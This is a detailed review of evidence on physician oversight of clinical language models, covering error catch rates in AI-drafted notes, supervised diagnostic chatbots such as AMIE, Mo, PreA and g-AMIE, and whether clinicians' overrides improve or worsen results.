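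There is almost no data on the second number, errors after signature. Taylor and colleagues had editing data from the scribe's vendor for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and signed 14.9% of the notes without changing anything. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Physicians who left a note unchanged were not necessarily careless, since those who rated drafts gave 68% of them a perfect score. But Taylor and colleagues did not check the signed notes against what patients and doctors had said.

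The Davis pilot's figure of 5.3% of drafts with a serious error counts only drafts in which physicians noticed and reported one. Applying the catch rate from the message experiment to this figure would suggest that about 4% of signed notes contain a serious error, but that estimate would be wrong because it treats errors physicians had already noticed as if they could still be missed. Neither percentage includes the errors they overlooked.

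In a preprint from a scribe vendor, which Fox and colleagues cite in both papers, clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the vendor's AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed most of the errors, or the automated reviewer may have flagged things that doctors wouldn't consider mistakes. The vendor doesn't say which figure is more accurate.

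Results are more encouraging for speech-recognition software, an older technology. *For the record*, a narrative review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites a study in which human review of notes produced by this software cut the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Review can therefore work very well on some drafts. But speech-recognition software mostly transcribes speech, so its mistakes often produce odd words or broken sentences. A scribe based on a language model composes the note, and its mistakes usually read like the rest of the text.

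Any count of errors in signed AI notes should also be compared with a count for notes that doctors write themselves. One vendor's study found hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and in 20% of physician-written notes for the same visits. Fox and colleagues used AI models to audit 98 clinician-written notes from two public research collections. Every note differed materially from its transcript, with an average of 10.7 discrepancies per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. That standard was severe, because a good short note omits some details on purpose. Even so, a signed AI note could contain errors and still be no worse than the note it replaced.

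Randomised trials could test whether clinicians catch errors in drafts, but so far they have mostly measured workload. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, draws its best evidence on scribes from two randomised trials. In one, Lukac and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to use one of two commercial scribes or to work as usual, and the physicians with scribes reported lower task load and less exhaustion. According to *One note in three*, that trial recorded errors through a survey and did not audit the notes.

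Surveys of users have the same weakness as self-ratings, because users cannot report errors they signed without noticing. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of the staff who answered a survey during an outpatient trial had seen hallucinations, including medications and drug allergies that nobody had discussed. These staff had caught at least some errors.

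A hospital could measure fairly directly how often physicians catch errors in drafts. It would record a random sample of visits with the patients' consent, let physicians sign their notes as usual, and have independent reviewers compare each recording with both the draft and the signed note. The physician caught any error that appears only in the draft and introduced any that appears only in the signed note.

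### What makes an error hard to catch

Researchers have suggested many reasons why clinicians miss errors in drafts but have tested very few. *For the record* suggests that omissions are particularly difficult to spot. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, however, physicians caught omissions about as often as wrong statements. The comparison rests on only four errors, so it can't rule out a real difference. But the physicians did badly on both kinds, so a hospital that warned its staff only about omissions would leave out the wrong statements they are also likely to miss.

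Automated checkers do detect false statements much more reliably than omissions. Fox and colleagues gave eight versions of an AI judge pairs of notes, one intact and one flawed, and measured how often the judge scored the flawed note lower. Guessing would give 50%. The judges scored the flawed note lower in 79–94% of pairs when the flaw was a false or altered statement, and in 50–63% when it was an omission. A hospital therefore can't assume that an automated second reader will find the omissions a physician misses.

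Repetition in notes may make some omissions even harder to catch. About a third of the facts in the notes that Fox and colleagues examined appeared in more than one place. If a scribe drops a finding from the examination section but mentions it in the conclusion, the note can seem complete. Even the best of the eight judges did little better than guessing on omissions of this type. Fox and colleagues found no published figure for how well people detect them.

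Length is another suggested cause of missed errors. GPT-4's drafts were about five times as long as the physicians' own replies in the Boston experiment, and drafts in other studies have generally been longer too. A longer draft gives the doctor more sentences to check and more places where an error could be. Doctors therefore probably catch a smaller share of the errors in longer drafts, but neither Biro and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested this by putting the same error into a short draft and a long one.

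The evidence on fluency is also indirect. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which health professionals judged 20 replies, half written by GPT-3.5 and half by doctors. They rated the model's replies higher for empathy and readability, but the accuracy ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups of replies. The experiment did not test whether good prose makes a reviewer less suspicious.

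Errors probably escape review more because they are plausible than because the draft is well written. In one consultation in the scribe census, the doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note recorded "500mg up to four times daily". That is half the maximum dose prescribed, but it is an ordinary entry in a medical note. In another, the recording was inaudible when a patient with chest pain answered the question about allergies, and the scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin. A doctor who did not remember the answer would have no reason to doubt the note, and might withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Fox and colleagues expect readers to miss invented details of this kind, but say they did not measure what a signing clinician catches.

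AHRQ warns that confirmation bias, along with complacency and automation bias, may lead reviewers to miss errors. A doctor who already thinks the dizziness is harmless may examine a reassuring draft less closely. AHRQ also mentions the generation effect, the finding that people remember what they have written better than what they have only read. If it applies to scribes, physicians who no longer write their own notes may remember visits less well and gradually lose some of the advantage of having been in the room. In the Davis pilot, the typical physician assessed the draft about four hours after the visit.

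Chen and colleagues come closest to measuring how a draft affects the reviewer, because they compared what the same physicians wrote with and without one. They showed that the draft changed the replies, but not which features of the draft were responsible or how many errors physicians missed as a result. To separate the causes, researchers would need to plant the same errors in drafts that differ in one respect at a time, such as length or error frequency, and randomly assign physicians to them.

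## Has physician supervision of models that talk to patients been tested?

Physician supervision of language models that talk to patients has not been tested directly. In the main studies, a physician watched each conversation or reviewed the result, so nobody knows how the same cases would have gone without a physician. The most informative study was a simulation with actors, which compared the model's notes before and after physicians edited them. The edits made the diagnosis worse more often than they made it better.

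### Live review in a Boston clinic

The AMIE study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center had the strictest supervision. Brodeur and colleagues had one of seven internists watch each chat over a video call. The internists had trained on four criteria for stopping a chat and a safety plan for each. They kept their cameras and microphones off while the patient typed, and could leave small mistakes for a debrief on the same call. After the first ten patients, the researchers paused recruitment to review the data, including the transcripts, then continued with the same protocol.

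The study screened out emergencies, pregnancy and mental health complaints, and required patients to have English as their primary language. Patients also needed a laptop or desktop computer, because the supervisor watched through a shared screen. Participants tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent care patients, more than half of whom were over 60. Supervision may have contributed to this difference by ruling out anyone who had only a phone.

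Of the 114 people who began the chat, 14 did not complete it. Seven had technical problems or departed from the protocol, and five ran into system failures. The other two wanted to discuss a pregnancy-related or mental health concern, which made them unsuitable, but the screening missed this because their charts listed a different complaint. Any clinic that screens by the booked complaint will meet such patients, and a model without a live supervisor would have to recognise them itself.

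No supervisor stopped any of the 100 completed chats, but supervisors spoke up in three. One asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient did not have. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's text, which described a past operation as upcoming. Only this last remark clearly corrected an error. The other two seem to have filled gaps in the conversation, which was easy to do while the patient was still on the call.

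AMIE's diagnoses were fairly good. Eight weeks after each visit, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output established the final diagnosis from the patient's medical record. Among the 98 patients who went on to see their doctor, AMIE's first suggestion matched the final diagnosis in 56%, its first three included it in 75%, and its full list of up to seven included it in 90%. No diagnostic test had confirmed the diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases, so AMIE was often being compared with a clinician's judgement. Many of the treating doctors had also read AMIE's list before making that judgement, which may have increased the agreement.

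For the remaining ten patients, the list contained neither the final diagnosis nor anything very close to it. The supervisors stopped none of those chats. They may have had no reason to, since the patient was about to see a doctor who could examine them and order tests. But the supervisors were looking for danger, so the fact that they didn't stop a chat is not evidence that its list of diagnoses was right.

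Evaluators also compared AMIE's management plans with the doctors' plans, without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The doctors had the advantage of an examination, the patient's record and, in most cases, AMIE's transcript. No patient, doctor or supervisor saw AMIE's plans during the study, so these ratings are evidence about the model but not about supervision.

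### What a stop that nobody used can prove

For this study, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on the rate of stops. The rate of dangerous chats could be higher, because a supervisor has to notice a danger before stopping a chat.

Write *d* for the share of chats that contain something dangerous enough to warrant a stop, and *c* for the share of those that the supervisor catches. If supervisors never stop a chat needlessly, the stop rate is *d* × *c*, and the chance of seeing no stops in 100 chats is

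(1 − *dc*)<sup>100</sup>.

The 3% bound therefore applies to the product *dc*, so the bound on *d* alone is 3% divided by *c*. If supervisors catch every danger, at most about 3% of chats are dangerous. If they catch half, up to about 6% could be dangerous. If they catch only 30%, roughly the share of planted errors that physicians caught in the experiment by Biro and colleagues, up to about 10% could be.

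The Boston supervisors probably did better than that. They had one conversation to follow and no inbox to clear, and a dangerous chat may be easier to recognise than a mistake in a drafted reply. But *c* can't be calculated from the study, because the supervisors stopped no chats. That could mean that none was dangerous, or that, say, three were and the supervisors missed them all.

The team also changed models during the study, replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 chats because responses were slow. Brodeur and colleagues expected only a minimal loss of performance. They may be right, but each version was tested in only about 50 chats, which gives an upper bound of about 6% for each even if the supervisors were perfect.

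Someone could estimate the catch rate by rereading the transcripts for dangers the supervisor missed. The researchers came fairly close to this. A panel of eight internists rated every conversation, and none rated a chat they had supervised. They gave unfavourable ratings to AMIE's questions about past illnesses in two cases, family history in four and medication in one. But these ratings measure how well AMIE took the history, and the researchers did not ask the panel to list what the supervisor should have caught.

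Patients knew that a physician was following the chat, which may also have changed how they behaved. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that it made them less likely to challenge AMIE with, for example, something they had read online about their condition. Such challenges can lead a language model to give worse answers. If patients did hold back, supervision made the chats safer without anyone intervening, and the same model might do worse with patients who use it alone.

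The patient's own doctor was meant to be a second check. Doctors returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 of those surveys they said they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary. At those 16 visits, the patient had seen a list of possible diagnoses that the doctor had not seen. Staff had to email the transcripts because the clinic's record system was not connected to AMIE, so closer integration might solve much of this problem.

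Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge in Google's own account of the work, *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, that a study without a control group cannot support numerical comparisons of AMIE with the usual workflow. They still treat the fact that no chat was stopped as evidence that the chats were safe.

### Fifteen minutes to hide a message

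An older study used a looser form of live review on more patients. Alan, a French health insurer, has let its members message doctors through an app since 2020. In 2024 it added Mo, a chatbot built from several models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) describes three weeks of Mo's use that autumn. The models are now long out of date, but the design is still relevant because the doctors had to judge every message.

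After Mo sent each message, a general practitioner (GP) had 15 minutes to rate it on a four-point scale. The lowest rating hid the message from the patient, and the GP then had to take over the conversation. The GP could also stop Mo at any time. At the end, the GP read the whole exchange, assessed it and wrote to the patient to confirm or add to the advice.

Mo sent 1,265 messages. The GPs rated 45 of them (3.6%) as poor and hid three. They found no inaccuracies in 95% of the 298 completed conversations. They flagged one conversation for potentially dangerous inaccuracies but considered none dangerous overall. Lizée and colleagues report that the three hidden messages caused no harm.

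Those three interventions show that GPs sometimes catch messages they consider unacceptable. They don't show what share of errors GPs catch, because the GPs who supervised the conversations also produced the ratings. Any error a GP overlooked would be missing from both the interventions and the count of inaccuracies. The requirement to take over could also have made GPs reluctant to hide a message that was bad but not alarming, and 45 poor messages stayed visible. Lizée and colleagues do not test either possibility.

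Mo typically answered within 0.2 minutes and patients within 1.1, and there were only about four Mo messages per conversation, so a whole conversation could be over in five or six minutes. A GP who used the full 15 minutes allowed for review would be reviewing advice that the patient had already read and perhaps acted on. The GPs may well have been much faster, but the study reports only that they reviewed messages within the limit.

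The researchers offered Mo to a random half of eligible patients, while the rest dealt only with a doctor. Patients offered Mo were slightly more satisfied, with an average score of 4.58 out of 5 compared with 4.42, but patients rated only a fifth of conversations. Because a GP supervised every Mo conversation, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of supervision. Alan funded the work, and five of the six researchers were employees with stock options.

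Mo also had an important safeguard before GP review. It classed 640 of 1,566 conversations as out of scope because they concerned insurance or administration, or because the patient showed signs of mental distress. The low rate of dangerous advice applies to the remaining conversations, which mostly involved young adults (average age about 32).

### A large trial with very brief review

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which had 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. Patients there often go straight to a specialist without a referral. The trial tested PreA, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. PreA took patients' histories on a phone and wrote the specialist a report with possible diagnoses, suggested tests and treatment recommendations.

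The researchers randomly assigned patients to use PreA alone, to use it with help from a medical assistant, or to see the specialist without using it. In the assisted group, called "PreA-human", the assistant guided patients through the app but did not check the medical content. The two PreA groups had similar results, and Tao and colleagues conclude that the chatbot can operate autonomously. This is true in the sense that patients could manage without technical help, but in both groups a specialist still read the report and saw the patient.

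The specialist's review came after the chat, just before the consultation, and took an average of 15 seconds. That is too short to check a history, a list of diagnoses and a treatment plan thoroughly, but the specialist could then ask the patient about anything that looked wrong. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA alone, after about three and a half minutes with the chatbot, and 4.41 minutes for those who did not use it.

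To test whether specialists were simply adopting PreA's conclusions, Tao and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the notes of specialists who had received a PreA report from the notes of those who had not. It did little better than chance. This seems to conflict with the Boston experiment by Chen and colleagues, where oncologists who edited GPT-4's drafts kept most of the drafts' content. The setting could explain the difference. The Chinese specialists read the report on the patient's phone, which was meant to stop them from copying it into their notes, and they wrote their notes after examining a real patient.

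In a commentary on the trial, *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Basu (2026) considers the classifier weak evidence. It detected no influence, but it did not show which of the model's suggestions doctors accepted, changed or rejected. The specialists' notes were also incomplete. PreA's reports directly contradicted the notes on history, diagnosis and tests in only 2.8–5.7% of cases, but in roughly a quarter to a third there was no note to compare.

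Basu also notes that the trial did not measure adverse events or check diagnoses against a reference standard. The consultation times came from platform and hospital records, so the trial can support the claim that consultations became shorter, but it cannot show whether the shorter ones were as safe. Basu wants future trials to count how often the chatbot leaves out an important finding, invents one or anchors the physician. Those counts would also supply much of what is missing from the Boston study.

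### Google's nationwide study

A larger American trial may follow. In *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced on 3 February that Google would work with Included Health, an American healthcare provider, to test conversational AI with patients recruited across the country. The study had not begun then and still needed ethics board approval. On 11 March, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam said larger studies with controlled comparisons were forthcoming.

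The trial is meant to compare the AI with standard clinical practice in online care, which would supply the comparison group that the Boston study lacked. But it might not reveal much about supervision. If a physician oversees every AI conversation, the results will reflect both the model and the physician. Separating their effects would require giving some patients a different level of oversight, and Schaekermann and Chen do not mention such a group or describe how physicians would supervise the system.

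### How delayed review works in g-AMIE

Assigning a dedicated physician to every chat is expensive, and patients have to wait until one is free. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to avoid both problems, called guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE. The system interviews the patient without giving personal medical advice, and a physician later reviews the case and decides what to tell the patient. It runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash and divides the work among three agents, each the same language model with its own instructions.

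The dialogue agent first takes a general history, updating a summary of the patient at each turn. When it has enough information for a provisional list of diagnoses, it asks questions meant to distinguish between them. It then reads its summary back to the patient for correction, invites questions and explains that a physician will receive the transcript.

The guardrail agent checks each reply before the patient sees it. If the reply contains a diagnosis based on the patient's own situation, or recommends a treatment, test, referral or other step tailored to the patient, the agent rewrites it, with up to three attempts per turn. The dizzy patient who wants to halve her blood pressure tablet would therefore get more questions from g-AMIE, and would have to wait for the doctor to tell her whether she should.

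The note agent turns the conversation into a SOAP note, a standard clinical format with four parts: what the patient reports (subjective), findings such as test results (objective), the likely diagnoses (assessment), and what to do next (plan). The agent writes the parts in that order, then drafts a message to the patient.

The physician reviews all this on a screen called the clinician cockpit, which Vedadi and colleagues designed with ten outpatient doctors. The transcript is on the left, the note in the middle and the message on the right. The physician can edit the note and the message, and must then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. Having the transcript next to the note should make errors easier to find.

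### The simulation and its results

The researchers wrote 60 scenarios for trained actors. Only half involved conditions that physician assistants are expected to handle independently under British guidance. Actors played each scenario once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician in the early years of independent practice, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Both groups of clinicians had to follow the same rule as g-AMIE against giving advice and write the same kind of note.

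Another 20 primary care physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the cases without knowing who had conducted the interview. The researchers told them to act as though they would be responsible for the patient. Independent physicians then rated the conversations, the notes before and after editing, and the reviewers' decisions.

| Result | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
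|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Messages accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| First diagnosis correct, by automated rating | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Scenarios where edits improved diagnostic quality | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |

The 90.0% depends on what counts as advice. The evaluator was never sure that g-AMIE had given any, but had doubts about six conversations. In one borderline example, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. Only one person judged each conversation. When three raters had labelled older AMIE dialogues turn by turn, they agreed 80% of the time. These results suggest that g-AMIE mostly kept to the rule, but they do not show that the guardrail agent was responsible. The dialogue agent also had instructions to withhold advice, and the main comparison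 did not include a version without the guardrail agent.

The human groups were at a disadvantage. Physicians normally connect their questions to a diagnosis and tell the patient what they think, but here they had to suppress that habit without special training. Vedadi and colleagues warn against taking the results as a measure of how these clinicians perform in practice.

Review took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier AMIE study. The saving is plausible because the model did the interview, but the figure compares two different studies, both of which used typed conversations with actors. Physicians took slightly longer to review g-AMIE's cases than those from the human groups, probably because its notes were wordier.

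### What the physicians' edits did

For g-AMIE, edits improved the diagnoses in four of 60 scenarios, left their quality about the same in 43 and made them worse in 13 (21.7%). The edits therefore did not improve the diagnoses in 93.3% of scenarios. The share of messages accepted was also 93.3%, but that is a separate measure.

Most of the 43 unchanged cases may not be a concern. By the automated rating, g-AMIE's list included the correct diagnosis in 91.7% of scenarios, so there was often little to improve. The human groups' weaker lists left more room for improvement, and edits helped them more often. Vedadi and colleagues also suggest regression towards the mean. When notes score unusually well the first time, part of the score is luck, and a second rating will tend to be lower even if the notes are equally good.

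The review does not look effective under either explanation. Across the three groups, the reviewers saw a clinically significant reason to edit about 40% of the sections they reviewed, but independent physicians who compared the edited and unedited versions found no significant improvement in the appropriateness of the diagnoses or management plans. In g-AMIE's plans, the edits generally made the recommended tests worse and the follow-up better.

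A hospital that tracked only acceptance could overestimate how well the system worked. Reviewers accepted 56 of g-AMIE's 60 messages (93%), but independent physicians considered the reviewer's decision appropriate in only 50% of the scenarios. In 43.3% they thought the message had not been edited appropriately, and in 6.7% they thought the reviewer had too little information.

The reviewers did consistently correct factual errors in g-AMIE's notes, according to Vedadi and colleagues. About one in eight of the notes contained a confabulation, a detail that did not match the conversation, and the human groups misremembered things at least as often. In one case g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore considered an inflamed gallbladder less likely. Vedadi and colleagues don't report what share of the errors the reviewers caught, and their finding comes from a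 qualitative reading of the edits, so it can't be compared directly with the result of the experiment by Biro and colleagues. It does suggest that reviewers may be better at checking facts against a transcript than at improving a diagnosis.

The reviewers may also have been right and the raters wrong. The scenarios did not specify a hospital, so a reviewer might have added a precaution that made sense in their own clinic but looked unnecessary to someone else. Some edits served billing or later care and would not improve a diagnostic rating. Vedadi and colleagues raise this problem, and add that standard measures of note quality may be unreliable for notes written by AI. But disagreement about half of the decisions is a problem for physician review whoever is right, because a patient's advice would depend heavily on which doctor read the case.

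The researchers concede that oversight did not reliably improve the combined performance of model and physician. They attribute this partly to the workflow, because the reviewers had no specific training in it and could not contact the patient directly. They expect the same system to do better once physicians are used to it. Familiarity may well improve results, but it might also make reviewers less careful, and the study tested neither possibility. All the researchers worked for Google, whose parent company paid for the study.

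### Live and delayed review compared

No study has compared live and delayed review with the same model and patients. The existing studies differ in what patients could read before a physician did, and in whether anyone checked for problems the physician had missed.

| Study | When a physician saw the output | What the patient had already read | Independent check on the physician |
|---|---|---|---|
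| Brodeur and colleagues (AMIE) | As it appeared | The same text, including possible diagnoses | Ratings of chat quality, but no search for missed dangers |
| Lizée and colleagues (Mo) | Within 15 minutes | Possibly the whole conversation | None |
| Tao and colleagues (PreA) | Just before the consultation | The whole conversation | Comparison of notes, but no count of harm |
| Vedadi and colleagues (g-AMIE) | After the interview | Questions and a summary, with advice mostly withheld | Ratings of the notes before and after edits |

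In live review, the Boston supervisor saw what AMIE wrote at the same time as the patient, so the supervisor could interrupt or correct a bad suggestion but could not stop the patient from reading it. If its guardrail works, g-AMIE's delayed review is safer in principle against a wrong diagnosis or a wrong dose, because the patient sees no advice until a physician approves it.

The weakness of reviewing the note later is that it may lack information the physician needs. If g-AMIE never asks about a symptom, the physician has to notice the gap and arrange a follow-up to fill it. g-AMIE covered only 64.2% of the warning-sign questions that the scenario writers had listed. Both human groups covered fewer, and a good clinician would not ask all of them, but a supervisor who is present can ask an important question that was missed. Two of the three remarks by the Boston supervisors concerned possible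 emergencies, and both would have been harder to make a day later.

Some systems use physicians more selectively. Vedadi and colleagues describe ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India. When the chatbot cannot answer a question, it passes the question to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply that the system keeps for future use. This saves a great deal of expert time, but it depends on the model detecting when it cannot answer correctly, because the midwives would never see a wrong answer that it gave confidently.

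Urgent cases are the hardest for delayed review. A patient who describes a heart attack needs to be told immediately to call an ambulance, but g-AMIE is supposed to withhold individual recommendations like this. A clinic would need an exception for emergencies, or a physician who reads those cases at once. Reviewers in the simulation often added instructions to escalate care, and in interviews they complained that the screen gave them too few ways to do it. The simulation used actors, so it did not test whether waiting harms urgent patients. The Boston study did not test this either, because none of its patients needed to go to an emergency department.

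## Can a clinician's override make the result worse?

Yes, and the risk grows as models improve, because reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs that they could make wrong. In the g-AMIE simulation, physicians' edits made the diagnosis worse about three times as often as they made it better. It is much less clear whether overrides harm patients in ordinary clinics. The best evidence on that comes from a trial in Kenya that did not mainly test overrides.

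### When review adds more errors than it removes

The formula introduced earlier gives the share of outputs that are wrong after review as *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*h*, where *e* is the model's error rate, *c* is the catch rate and *h* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers catch 60% of errors and spoil 2% of correct outputs. The table shows the effect on 1,000 outputs.

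| Model's error rate | Wrong before review | Errors caught | Errors added | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 60 | 18 | 58 |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 19 | 39 |
| 2% | 20 | 12 | 19.6 | 27.6 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.6 | 20 | 20.4 |

Equally skilled reviewers cut a 10% error rate to 5.8% but raise a 2% rate to about 2.8%. Review breaks even when the errors caught, *ec*, equal the errors added, (1 − *e*)*h*. This happens when the model's error rate, *e*, is *h*/(*c* + *h*), or about 3.2% with these numbers. If the model errs less often than that, review increases the number of errors.

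A physician who comes to trust a good model may change fewer outputs, which would lower both *c* and *h*. Errors also differ in severity. In the 2% row, reviewers remove 12 errors and add about 20. Review still reduces total harm if the errors they remove are, on average, more than about 1.6 times as harmful as the ones they add. That seems quite possible, but checking it would require a study that grades the severity of both kinds of error.

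### A trial of 9,691 patients in Kenya

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at 16 clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi, where patients are treated by clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma. The researchers assigned 52 officers to use the clinics' electronic record with a tool called AI Consult and 51 to use the record without it.

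AI Consult sent what the officer typed, without the patient's identity, to the May 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returned comments with a green, yellow or red signal, with red meaning a critical concern. Officers could accept, adapt or ignore the advice.

In this trial the model reviewed the clinician's work, which is roughly the reverse of the usual physician-in-the-loop arrangement. The trial therefore measured what a model adds to a clinician's work and did not test the effect of a clinician reviewing a model's output.

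The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of family physicians judged each reported event without knowing whether the officer had used the model. The final analysis excluded patients who lost contact with the researchers or had seen more than one officer.

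Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the model and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), and a ratio below 1 means lower odds of failure with the model. But the raw counts give a ratio of about 1.08, which means slightly higher odds of failure with the model.

The likely explanation is that the two groups' patients were distributed differently across the clinics. The researchers randomised officers, and each clinic had only about six, so chance could easily leave the groups unbalanced. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the model and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at Zimmerman tended to do worse whoever treated them, the group with the model would look worse in the raw totals even if the model helped.

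In a made-up example, treatment at clinic A fails in 4% of patients without the model and 3% with it. At clinic B, it fails in 1% without the model and 0.8% with it. If officers with the model see 3,000 patients at A and 1,000 at B, they have 98 failures in 4,000 patients, or about 2.5%. If officers without it see 1,000 at A and 3,000 at B, they have 70, or about 1.8%. The model lowers the failure rate at each clinic, but the combined rate is higher with it, a reversal statisticians call Simpson's paradox.

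The adjusted analysis allows for differences between clinics and between officers, so that one busy officer with poor results does not distort the total. It is the better guide to the model's effect, but it does not establish a benefit, because the interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. The estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers had planned a trial large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, but an effect that large now looks unlikely.

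The estimates favoured the model at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than 14 independent estimates would be, because the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of all of them.

The model improved the records. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that the panel would rate the diagnosis or treatment plan highly were about 1.7 times as high with the model as without it. Correct use of antibiotics or malaria drugs did not clearly differ. Six patients died and 27 were hospitalized during the trial, and the reviewers attributed none of these events to the model. But detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

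The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the study. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

### What the officers did with red alerts

The trial's closest evidence on overrides comes from the panel's review of 1,000 red alerts. The panel rated the model's advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 91.8% of them, at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%, and neutral in the rest. Officers fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and ignored it in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of the officers' decisions unjustified.

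Even if all 195 decisions to follow the advice fully were unjustified because the advice was bad, the other 521 of the 716 unjustified decisions were departures from it. So at least 521 of the 805 departures, or about 65%, were unjustified.

This does not give a value for *h*, though it looks bad for the officers. Red alerts appear only when the model rates an officer's decision as a serious mistake, so they are not representative of its output. The panel also judged from records, while the officer had met the patient and might have known, for example, that she could not afford a test. Agweyu and colleagues do not report whether patients did worse when officers ignored an alert.

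Some overrides were necessary, because an officer who followed every alert in the sample would have accepted 42 pieces of unsafe or inappropriate advice along with 918 good ones.

The officers' resistance contrasts with the Boston experiment on reply drafts, where oncologists kept most of what GPT-4 wrote. Effort may explain part of the difference, since accepting a draft saves work but accepting a red alert means redoing a plan one has just finished. If so, the same physician might be too trusting of drafts and too resistant to alerts.

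Penda had already tried to make the alerts easy to accept. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that the first version used fixed decision trees, which could not handle the variety of cases clinicians saw. The next version used a language model and improved care somewhat, but Penda wanted AI Consult to step in at key decisions without tiring clinicians with alerts.

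Korom and colleagues then studied a nearly identical version of AI Consult over about 40,000 visits. In Agweyu and colleagues' summary, records became more complete and clinicians adhered better to clinical standards, which led to fewer diagnostic and treatment errors. The later trial also found better records but no clear fall in treatment failure. The two results are compatible because many errors will not send a patient back to the clinic within 14 days, and a failure rate of 2% left little room for improvement. Ignored alerts and Penda's existing audits and peer review may also have weakened the effect.

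### Whether the physician or the model should answer first

An older experiment suggested that physicians may fail to use a model's good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians an hour to work through six written cases. Half had only their usual resources, and the other half could also use GPT-4. The physicians' median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

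The physicians used GPT-4 as a reference tool and had no finished answer to approve or reject, so some may never have obtained the answer that scored 92%. We therefore can't conclude from the result that they overrode correct answers. Feldman (2025), in *Examining the Effectiveness of Using AI Tools in Practice*, notes that they received no specific guidance on how to use the model. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, lists poor prompting, attachment to a first impression and dismissal of correct suggestions as possible causes, and adds that the trial tested none of them.

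A second trial by the same group found no such gap. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) asked 92 physicians to manage five written cases. Those with GPT-4 averaged 43.0%, almost the same as GPT-4 alone. The scoring deducted no points for bad decisions, so a physician who added a harmful step to a good plan would have kept the same score. In a separate analysis, raters judged that about 7.7% of responses from physicians with GPT-4 and 7.5% from those without it could cause severe harm.

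*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reused the 2024 cases to test a version of GPT-4 designed to collaborate with physicians. Some of the 70 physicians saw the model's diagnoses before giving their own, while others answered first and then saw the model's. In both groups, the system then compared the two sets of answers, pointed out disagreements and criticised each diagnosis.

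| Experiment | Physicians without the model | Physicians with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, management (means) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Everett and colleagues, diagnosis (means) | 75% | 85% if the model went first, 82% if the physician did | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect differences of about 10 points or more. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 points higher. Neither group differed significantly from the model alone.

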